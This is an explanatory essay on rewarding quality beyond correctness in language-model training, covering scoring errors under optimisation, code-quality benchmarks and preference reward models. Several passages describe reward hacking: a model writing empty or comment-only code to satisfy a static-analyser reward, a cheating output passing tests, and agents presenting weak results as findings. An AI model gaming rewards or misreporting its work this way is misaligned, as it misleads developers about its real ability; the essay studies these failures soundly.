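Suppose a measure is equal to the true quality of an output plus an error. Let quality have a standard deviation of 1 and the error a standard deviation of $\sigma$, with both following independent bell curves around zero. If a developer takes the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs, its quality and its error are on average

$$\frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{m_n\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

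where $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.77 for 16 draws. With $\sigma = 1$, the best of 16 outputs scores about 2.5, half of it quality and half of it error. The score exaggerates the improvement, but the improvement is real. Small, well-behaved errors like these don't make optimisation dangerous.

Rare, large scoring errors, however, are more likely to turn up as more recipes are scored. Suppose one recipe in a thousand gets a score so inflated that it beats every accurately scored recipe. The chance of finding at least one is 1.6% among 16 recipes, 63% among 1,000 and over 99% among 5,000. A cook choosing from a few suggestions may never see one. In a training run that generates 16 recipes a round, one will appear about once every 63 rounds at first. Each update then makes similar recipes more likely, so the next one should appear sooner.

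A reward can rise without the improvement it is meant to measure, whether it targets correctness or quality. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which a reward computed by a program rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When Motwani and colleagues used a judge model with a fixed rubric to score stories, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model did not consistently improve.

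A pass-or-fail check limits the reward for an error, because an output that exploits a loophole can't score higher than a correct one. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs are right and the last passes the tests by cheating. All 16 receive a reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and doesn't reinforce the cheating. If the problem is too hard and only the cheating output passes, its advantage is +3.87, and the update pushes the model strongly towards cheating. Loopholes in a check therefore matter most on tasks that the model can't yet do. With a graded score, an output that exploits a loophole can score higher than the best honest one, so cheating can be rewarded on easy requests too.

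The fifth premise therefore holds, but it applies to rewards for correctness as well as quality. The risk is greater for quality because its measures tend to leave out more and because their errors can raise a score further above what an honest answer would get.

### Does the difference show in what models can do?

If checkable tasks are easier to reward, models should be better at them, or improve faster, or both. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. It cites the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote.

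That study gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.

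The agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This fits the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. It also suggests that good criticism isn't much use to a model that can't act on it, although a developer might still be able to train on it.

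Some of the failures involved clear standards. Both papers broke strict length limits, which a program could have checked. The study covers only two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI had written them. It also describes a single point in time, so it can show a gap but not whether the gap is growing.

*Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, is better evidence about the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. It also notes that developers targeted those two areas. Some of the difference may therefore reflect developers' focus, although they chose those areas partly because the work is easy to check.

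The evaluation organisation METR reports that models are improving both on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks that are hard to score (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One of the hard-to-score tasks was to design a new evaluation for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, where models a year ago were clearly below it. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

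Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Todd treats checkability as a matter of degree and thinks AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. On one benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. On another, models rate conceptual arguments in philosophy and AI safety, and they should match human experts by the first half of 2028 if the trend continues. Readers' ratings of AI fiction have also risen steadily. Todd grants that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

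These examples are useful, but they are not a random sample of hard-to-check work, because they include only tasks that someone has found a way to score. Readers' ratings are also less reliable because developers train models on similar ratings, and a model can get better at pleasing raters without writing better. Still, it would be surprising if so many different measures rose together without any real improvement.

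The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because the gap between checkable and hard-to-check tasks can grow even if progress on both is equally fast. Newsroom America reports the original METR trend as a doubling every four months in the length of task that models can complete. Suppose hard-to-check tasks follow the same trend two years behind, which is six doublings, or a factor of 64. When models can do eight-hour checkable tasks, they can do hard-to-check tasks of seven and a half minutes. A year later, the figures are 64 hours and one hour. The gap has grown from under 8 hours to 63, although the lag is still two years. Nobody has measured hard-to-check work well enough to know whether it follows such a trend.

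Some older evidence supports separating how well AI systems perform from how fast they improve. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's 2025 paper of that name, describes 16 factors that make a task "messy", including mistakes that can't be undone and success that is hard to measure. Messiness lowered AI systems' performance more than people's, but the systems improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks.

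Checkability also leaves a good deal of agents' performance unexplained. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the performance of coding agents in the company's own research as uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models), even though tests and timings can presumably check much of that code. By contrast, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. That job was long and messy, but it was easy to check whether the app had reached the store.

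Models seem to perform worse on tasks where success is hard to check. There is less evidence that they are also improving more slowly on those tasks, and it doesn't separate the effect of the reward from other possible causes.

### Six qualities on four scales

All five premises hold in some form, but they don't separate correctness from everything else. Checks give consistent results, though not always correct ones. Judgement is the only way to measure a quality when any number would be a proxy for it. People often disagree about taste without anyone being wrong, but this is less common with style and isn't why experts disagree about health. Unlisted defects and exploited errors affect rewards for both correctness and quality, but usually affect quality rewards more.

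A developer can get more use out of asking about each quality separately:

| Quality | Can a program check it? | Do informed judges agree? | How soon does the truth come out? | How complete is the usual measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Yes | Yes, on the same setup | As soon as the tests finish | Complete for passing, partial for correctness |
| Running time | Yes | Yes, on the same machine | As soon as the program finishes | Nearly complete, for the inputs tried |
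| Readability | In part, such as sentence length | Mostly | When someone reads or uses the text | Low for formulas, higher for readers |
| Tone | Hardly | Partly, depending on reader and occasion | On reading | Low for word lists, higher for readers |
| Healthiness | In part, such as salt and calories | Mostly, among experts | After months or years | Partial |
| One person's taste | No, without that person's verdicts | No | On eating | Nearly complete, if that person is the judge |

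Running time belongs with the tests, although engineers would call it a non-functional requirement. Healthiness does worst on delay, and agreement among experts can't fully make up for that because they are also predicting the outcome. Taste does badly on the first two scales, but the eater's own verdict on a dinner is about as good a measure as possible. It is hard to collect enough of these verdicts, because each eater has one dinner a night and a training run may need thousands of scores.

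## Code quality once the tests pass

Code is a good place to study quality apart from correctness, because a test suite can hold correctness roughly fixed. Two programs that pass the same tests can still differ in speed, readability and security, and researchers can measure each of these separately. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve such qualities in code from language models. It cites a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the server programs that worked correctly.

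### Five instruments

A static analyser is a program that reads code without running it and reports anything that breaks its rules, such as an unused variable, a function with too many branches, or user input that reaches a database unchecked. It takes little compute and gives consistent results, but it finds only what its rules describe, and analysers have different rules. When two analysers checked the same generated programs, Bandit flagged 28% to 46% as insecure and CodeQL flagged 9.1% to 17%. In a separate test, CodeQL found 27 of 120 vulnerabilities that people had confirmed by hand.

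To score speed, researchers time a program against a reference solution, usually a human's, but running times are noisy. In one experiment that Kadam cites, they varied by 12% between runs, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. The tests may also require too little computation to show a difference in speed. When researchers re-ran 1,538 tasks from four speed benchmarks, only 6.11% of the supposedly fast solutions were significantly faster than the ordinary ones.

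An exploit test attacks the running program. A successful attack proves that the program has a vulnerability, but the tests cover only the attacks someone wrote, and a program that does nothing passes all of them. The better benchmarks therefore count only programs that both work and resist attack.

A judge model can rate readability, which the other instruments barely measure. On one benchmark, the correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, and in other experiments, renaming variables or adding comments changed judges' scores. Kadam's judge, which had a written rubric and a correction for length, did much better. Its rank correlation with the average of two human raters was 0.72.

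Last, a maintainer can decide whether to merge a change into the project. Maintainers can object to anything, including faults that no rule mentions. But they are slow and expensive, and they see the code before anyone has had to use or maintain it.

### Most studies use one instrument

Only 70 of the 628 studies measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. A typical security study, for example, doesn't show whether its safer code was also harder to read. Studies checked correctness more often, but they reported nearly three in ten improvements without indicating whether the code still worked as well as before.

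Techniques that optimize for a single automated score tend to raise it without improving the code. Kadam's examples include fixes that passed CodeQL's checks but that human reviewers rejected, a perfect maintainability score earned by deleting code, and good timings that came from caching.

Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the screening and data extraction for the review, and Kadam checked its decisions. A second coder agreed with 79% of its classifications of effects as positive or negative, so the finer counts are approximate, but errors at that rate would not turn 70 studies into a majority.

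### A reward for clean code alone

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case of gaming. Its method, REAL, uses a detector built on static analysis. For security tasks, the detector looks for flaws such as SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into an input field. For maintainability, it runs MyPy, a tool that reports missing or inconsistent type labels in Python code. The reward is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise.

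In early experiments with this reward alone, the model learned to write empty code or only comments. The detector was working as designed, since an empty program has no flaws, just as a blank recipe has no salt. Yao and colleagues then added the share of unit tests passed:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}}$$

Code that doesn't run gets a reward of −1. The table gives results on 519 programming problems for the smallest and largest models trained, which have 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. "Clean" means that MyPy found no problems in the code.

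| Reward | Small: passes tests | Small: clean | Small: both | Large: passes tests | Large: clean | Large: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20% | 22% | 5% | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| Tests only | 25% | 17% | 8% | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| Detector only | 4% | 100% | 4% | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| Tests and detector | 31% | 96% | 29% | 67% | 92% | 62% |

When the reward came only from the detector, the small model nearly stopped solving problems. The large model lost only about three points, so a quality-only reward doesn't always lead to empty files. Type labels are also easy to add, because a correct label doesn't change what the program does. A reward for good structure would probably conflict with correctness more often. Since the same detector supplied both the reward and the final score, the "clean" columns show that the models learned to satisfy MyPy, but not that they learned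 to write maintainable code.

The reverse experiment trained models on tests alone, using a set of database tasks. The share of the large model's programs that passed the tests rose from 65% to 87%, but the share free of detected flaws fell from 88% to 6%. The two smaller models also ended below 10%. Rewarding correctness clearly shifted the balance between safe and unsafe correct programs, though in theory it should not. The reason may be that pasting the user's input straight into a query is the simplest way to get the right answer. With both rewards, 86% of programs passed the tests and none had a detected flaw.

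REAL's combined reward is a weighted sum, which leaves a loophole. If quality and tests count equally, a function that runs but returns nothing earns 0.5, while a program that passes 80% of its tests and has one flaw earns 0.4. Training overcame this problem, presumably because the models could already write some clean programs that passed at least one test. Making the quality reward conditional on passing the tests would close the loophole. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), describes one method of this kind, Posterior-GRPO, which gives its preference reward only to code that has passed its tests.

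### Techniques against repeated sampling

Many techniques for improving code call the model several times, for instance to write a program, criticise it and revise it. Comparing the result with a single attempt is unfair, because the extra calls might have helped however the developer used them. The natural baseline is best-of-n sampling, which draws n programs for the same task and keeps the one that ranks highest.

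Kadam ran this comparison on four models, with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls per task. The best-of-n baseline discarded programs that failed the example tests in the prompt, then kept the remaining program with the lowest weighted count of analyser findings. To avoid favouring best-of-n, Kadam also compared results on code complexity, a judge's rating and two sets of exploit tests, none of which were used in the ranking. At four calls, best-of-n matched or beat each of five common approaches (quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a separate reviewer, and retrieved examples) in at least 13 of 16 comparisons.

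A broader test applied 66 published techniques to one model, Gemma 4 31B. On average scores, 51 of them improved their main target over a single attempt. Only one beat best-of-n by more than the 95% interval, and 22 fell below it by that much. If all 66 were as good as best-of-n, chance would produce one or two apparent winners and as many apparent losers. Luck may well explain the one winner, but it can't explain all 22 losers.

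The techniques may still be useful. The typical interval on the security benchmark was about six points either way, so a real gain of four points could have gone unnoticed. Kadam matched the number of calls only roughly in this broader test, and different techniques might work better with a different model. Even so, a developer who wants better code from a given model should probably try generating four programs before building anything more elaborate.

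One technique did clearly beat best-of-n on analyser counts. In an analyser feedback loop, the model receives up to three of the analyser's complaints, revises the program, and keeps the revision if it still passes the example tests and has fewer complaints. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B:

| | One attempt | Best of 4 | Analyser loop, 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
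| Programs with a reported security issue | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
| Judge's rating of readability and maintainability (1–5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Server programs that work and resist attack | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |

The loop more than halved the reported security issues compared with best-of-n, but its programs were no better at resisting attacks. The judge rated its code below best-of-n's on all four models, though above a single attempt on three of them. Human ratings leaned the same way by 0.14 points, within the margin of error. So the loop's code had improved much less than the analyser's counts suggested.

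Both methods used the same analysers, but the loop did worse on the other measures. One likely reason is that best-of-four can only choose among programs the model would have written anyway, while the loop keeps editing a program until particular warnings disappear. However, on both Gemma models, best-of-n passed fewer of the hidden tests in HumanEval+, a set of short coding problems, as it sampled more programs.

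The loop also reduced correctness on HumanEval+, even though it checked the code against the example tests. Gemma 4 31B scored 9.9 points lower than it did with a single attempt. Correctness did not fall this way on problems from programming contests held after the models were trained. The HumanEval+ problems are older and probably in the training data, and the model already solved 96% of them, so its score had little room to improve.

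### Asking for quality in the prompt

In Kadam's single-call comparison, simply asking for good code, with an added instruction that named the desired quality, increased maintainability issues on all four models by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines. It barely changed complexity or the judge's ratings. The prompts already included the benchmark's own quality requirement, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra instruction.

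Detailed instructions may improve code style more than brief ones. Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, compared one-line requests, such as to avoid "code smells" (signs of poor design), with fuller statements based on the ISO/IEC quality standard. The fuller statements listed constraints and acceptance criteria, such as a limit on nesting depth. On 164 short problems, GPT-5.4 broke fewer style conventions when given the fuller statements. When the request was for speed, for example, violations fell from 0.88 to 0.69 per ten lines. Correctness did not reliably improve, and it fell on the stricter tests when the request was for careful error handling. Writing the same content as structured data (JSON) instead of prose made almost no difference.

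The two results are compatible, because Pereira replaced a short request with a detailed one, while Kadam added a short request to a prompt that already had one. Telling a model which faults to avoid seems to work better than naming the desired quality. But both studies rely heavily on analyser counts here, and a prompt that lists the kinds of faults an analyser checks for has an advantage on that measure.

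### Code that agents keep extending

A badly structured program can work well until someone needs to change it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving coding agents 36 problems, divided into 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then Go, Rust and Java. The agent has to build on its own earlier code, so if it wrote Python-specific logic everywhere in the first stage, the later stages are harder.

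Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of the program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. Each function $f$ has a mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

where CC, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass. Take a program with one function of 100 lines and a CC of 12, and four of 25 lines and a CC of 3. The large function has a mass of 120 and the others 15 each, so erosion is 120/180, or 0.67.

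No agent completed any problem with every test passing. The best agent, running on GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240, repeating the same two branches for each of seven command-line options.

Human-written code also decays, but less. Average erosion was 0.34 across 473 open-source Python projects, compared with 0.68 for the agents, and it rose over time in 53% of the projects. The rates are only roughly comparable, because a stage in the benchmark and a change in a real project aren't the same amount of work.

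Agents started with cleaner code when their prompt listed wasteful patterns to avoid. With GPT 5.5, the prompt cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code mostly kept getting worse at the same rate as without the prompt, and the share of stages where every test passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

The agents never saw their erosion scores, so they had no reason to game them. But erosion would be easy to exploit as a reward. An agent could split the large function in the example above at an arbitrary point, which would bring both halves under the cutoff and reduce erosion to zero without making the program any easier to follow.

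These agents ran on older models, such as GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Kadam later ran SlopCodeBench on 13 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and found that models that solved more repository tasks also wrote code that eroded much less (a correlation of −0.97). On short programs, too, stronger models wrote cleaner and safer code without any special technique. But success at programming contests correlated only weakly with the efficiency of the code (0.22). Stronger models did better on benchmarks that explicitly asked for a speed-up, so they may be able to write faster code but do so only when speed is the task.

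More capable models wrote more secure code, but their code still passed security tests far less often than functional tests. On a benchmark of real repositories, the gap between the two pass rates was 38 to 44 percentage points for the leading models.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure all of this at once by asking whether a project's maintainer would merge the model's change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. A change that passes them all earns weighted points for meeting the other criteria, such as style and readability.

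Tests and scripts check what they can. For example, one check runs the model's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A language model grades qualities such as readability. Each task's author looked for loopholes by playing a lazy or hostile programmer and trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution. The author then tried to write a good solution that the criteria would wrongly reject.

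One task is to write a single function that prints all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same today, so no test of behaviour would catch this. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a different place, only the first line will go there. The maintainer had classed this problem as a blocker.

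Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at launch, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

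Cognition also trains its own model, SWE-2, by reinforcement learning, starting from the open model Kimi K3 (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, ahead of Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon, but only 23.9% on version 2.0, behind both. Kimi K3 fell by about as much, from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 therefore led Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions, which suggests that the gain from its extra training was not specific to the old test.

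A maintainer's merge decision is in most ways a better target than an analyser count, because the maintainer considers the whole change and will have to look after it. FrontierCode, however, doesn't record merge decisions. Maintainers write their requirements in advance, and programs and a language model check the code against them, so the score is a prediction of what the maintainers would decide. Kadam found that the quality part of the rubric lowered the leading models' scores by only 1 to 8 points, which suggests that the models lose most of their marks for code that doesn't do its job rather than for style.

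Collecting enough actual merge decisions for training would be hard. Writing the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took over 6,000 hours. Maintainers may also reject good code because they don't want the feature, and two maintainers may want different things.

They also accept code with faults. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted, often because reviewers found subtle errors in the adopted change. In one case, an AI agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in the project's version. A merge is therefore still a proxy for quality, based on what a careful person can see at the time. A more direct measure of maintainability would be to give the code to another developer some months later, ask for a new feature, and record how long it takes and what breaks.

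## Learning a quality from comparisons

Most people can read two recipes and pick the one they would rather cook, even though nobody can write a formula for an inviting recipe. Developers therefore show raters two outputs for the same request, record which one each rater prefers, and train a reward model to predict the choices. This method can only capture what raters can judge when they choose, so it leaves out most long-term effects.

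### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which statisticians had long applied to ranking sports teams. It turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first output, $y$, to the second, $y'$:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

If the rewards are equal, each output wins half the time. If they differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, then $e^{-\ln 3}$ is one third and the better output wins 75% of the time. Doubling the difference raises this to 90%.

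Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(y^+)-r(y^-))}\right)$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $y^+$ is the output the rater chose and $y^-$ the one the rater turned down. A gap of ln 3 in the right direction adds 0.29 to the loss, and the same gap in the wrong direction adds 1.39. If 75 of 100 raters prefer fried rice to boiled cabbage, the loss is smallest when the gap is exactly ln 3.

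Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions about raters that leads to this formula. Every output has one true value. Each rater misjudges that value by their own amount and picks the output that looks better to them, and the differences between these errors follow a fixed curve. Under these assumptions, two people disagree about vinegar because at least one of them has misjudged the dish, not because their tastes differ.

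Sun and colleagues also point out that reward models have little data on each output. A public league table of 130 chatbots drew on 1.7 million comparisons, so each chatbot had over 26,000 matches. In reward modelling, each output usually appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore can't estimate each recipe's value separately. It has to learn which features of a text are associated with being chosen, which also lets it score a recipe that nobody has rated. It may learn the wrong features. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models favour jargon and vague claims more than people do.

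### What comparisons leave open

Raters only compare recipes for the same cupboard, so adding 5 to the reward of every recipe for one cupboard changes none of the predicted choices. It doesn't change the trained policy either, because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which also rises by 5. But if the planner gets higher rewards on rice than on lentils, a developer can't conclude that it is better at cooking rice, because the difference could come from such an offset.

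Within one set of options, raters' mistakes are useful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-free comparisons reveal the order of the options but not the distances between them. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 would fit such data as well as 1, 2 and 100. If raters instead make mistakes as the formula assumes, more often when two options are close, the frequency of mistakes reveals the distances.

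A large gap in reward therefore means that raters rarely disagree, not that they care much about the difference. If all 100 raters prefer the recipe without a spelling mistake, the best-fitting gap is infinite, even though they may all care very little.

The size of the gaps between rewards matters in training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying all rewards by a number has the same effect as dividing β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, by that number. Suppose the starting model gives two recipes equally often, and their rewards differ by ln 3. With β at 1, the best policy gives the higher-reward recipe three times as often as the other. If the rewards double, it gives that recipe nine times as often. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still train different policies. GRPO cancels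 a uniform change of scale when it divides by the group's standard deviation, but it doesn't cancel an uneven change, such as stretching only the gap at the top.

Finite data make the reward even more ambiguous. If the recipe that raters chose was always both the shorter and the sourer of the two, a reward for brevity and a reward for sourness would fit the data equally well but train very different dinner planners.

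### A 75% win rate can mean two things

When 75% of raters prefer the fried rice, each rater might pick it three times out of four, or three quarters of them might always pick it and the rest never. If each person gives one anonymous comparison, both cases produce the same data and the same score gap of ln 3.

More information about the raters can distinguish between them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of at least three outputs, not just pairwise comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of comparisons by the same person to estimate how much people differ. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time each rater took to choose.

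Most training pools users' choices. Suppose 60% of users rank three dinners A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of users who prefer each row's dinner to each column's. It also shows the rewards that fit best if every pair is compared equally often, with C's reward set to zero.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
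| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

Most users prefer dinner A to B, and A to C, yet B gets the highest reward. Under the fitted rewards, 58% of users would choose B over A, but only 40% do. No set of three rewards can match all three pairwise percentages. The best fit matches each dinner's average win rate exactly but gets the individual pairs wrong. A dinner with a higher reward has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so the rewards must rank the dinners in the same order as their average win rates.

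Putting B first is defensible because it is everybody's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. Voting theorists call this way of ranking the Borda count, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe it as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. The usual criticism is that it rewards blandness. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries rank first, winning 50.3% of comparisons against either rival, although their average value to users is lower. Despite the narrow margin, a policy that picks the highest score would write only medium summaries. Lambert, in *Beyond “Just Style”*, suggests that training on the average preferences of many labellers is also why models become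 wordy.

The dinner with the highest reward can change even if nobody's preferences do. B's lead comes from beating C every time, so it depends on how often C appears. If C makes up less than a fifth of the dinners in the comparisons, and A and B appear equally often, A gets the highest reward. More data won't help, because the result depends on the mix of dinners. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the mix may depend more on the model's output than on any decision by the developer. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a survey of 5,101 Americans about electric cars, where a modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed which one ranked first.

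Cleaning the data can change the result too. Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair and discard the split as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with a rule that counts majority victories, and A wins under that rule.

Users could also change the winner by lying. If the 60% who like A best falsely ranked B last, B's average would drop from 0.7 to 0.4, and A would win.

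### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks options by Borda count, whatever the "hidden context". Hidden context is their term for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions the rater had, or what day of the week it was.

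The proof assumes unlimited data, a finite set of options, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each option any number. It also assumes that a best fit exists. The condition for this, given in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026), is that a chain of preferences leads from every option to every other. The dinner example meets this condition even though nobody prefers C to B, because some people prefer C to A and others prefer A to B. In CoVal, a set of real ratings from OpenAI, 1,320 of 1,399 cases met it. Siththaranjan and colleagues cover cases that don't meet the condition by adding a small penalty on large rewards.

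Real reward models don't meet these conditions exactly, and their results can then be worse than a Borda count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof about reward models that score each option by adding up its weighted features. With only a few features, such a model can rank one option above another even though every rater prefers the second. This can happen because the model must use the same weights for every comparison, and weights that suit the other comparisons can rank this pair incorrectly.

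The fitted reward follows average benefit to users if people's departures from the average are random and equally spread for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where they aren't. A chatbot helps school students apply to university, and most of its users come from well-off families. These students would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government grants for low-income students. Reading about the grants takes them only a few seconds, but the information could decide whether a poorer student can afford to go. Comparisons count each choice once, however much depends on it, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Processing the comparisons differently wouldn't reliably fix this, because the same choices would arise if the poorer students barely cared.

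Counting every choice equally does have an advantage. A reward that reflected how strongly people feel would give a small group with extreme preferences a great deal of influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

They also tested a case where the hidden context was the raters' instructions. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful reply in half the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then gave the models pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm.

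| Reward model | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the model learned a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A reply that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because raters following different instructions disagreed about it. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range roughly halved the preference for harmful replies and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. This approach would be less suitable for dinners, where wide disagreement may only reflect differences in taste, such as whether people like vinegar.

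### Can one number represent a preference?

Everyone in the dinner example has a consistent ranking, and the trouble comes from combining them. But one person's choices can also go in a circle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes such cycles to different attributes deciding different comparisons. Imagine an eater who picks whichever of two dinners is better on at least two of taste, speed and health:

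| | Taste | Speed | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fried rice | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Cabbage soup | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Omelette | Worst | Best | Middle |

The fried rice beats the soup on taste and speed, the soup beats the omelette on taste and health, and the omelette beats the fried rice on speed and health. A single reward can't represent these choices, because scoring the fried rice above the soup and the soup above the omelette also puts the fried rice above the omelette.

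A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's are consistent. If a third of raters rank three dinners A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three dinners the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. That can't be true of every kind of disagreement, because with three options and rankings drawn at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9%.

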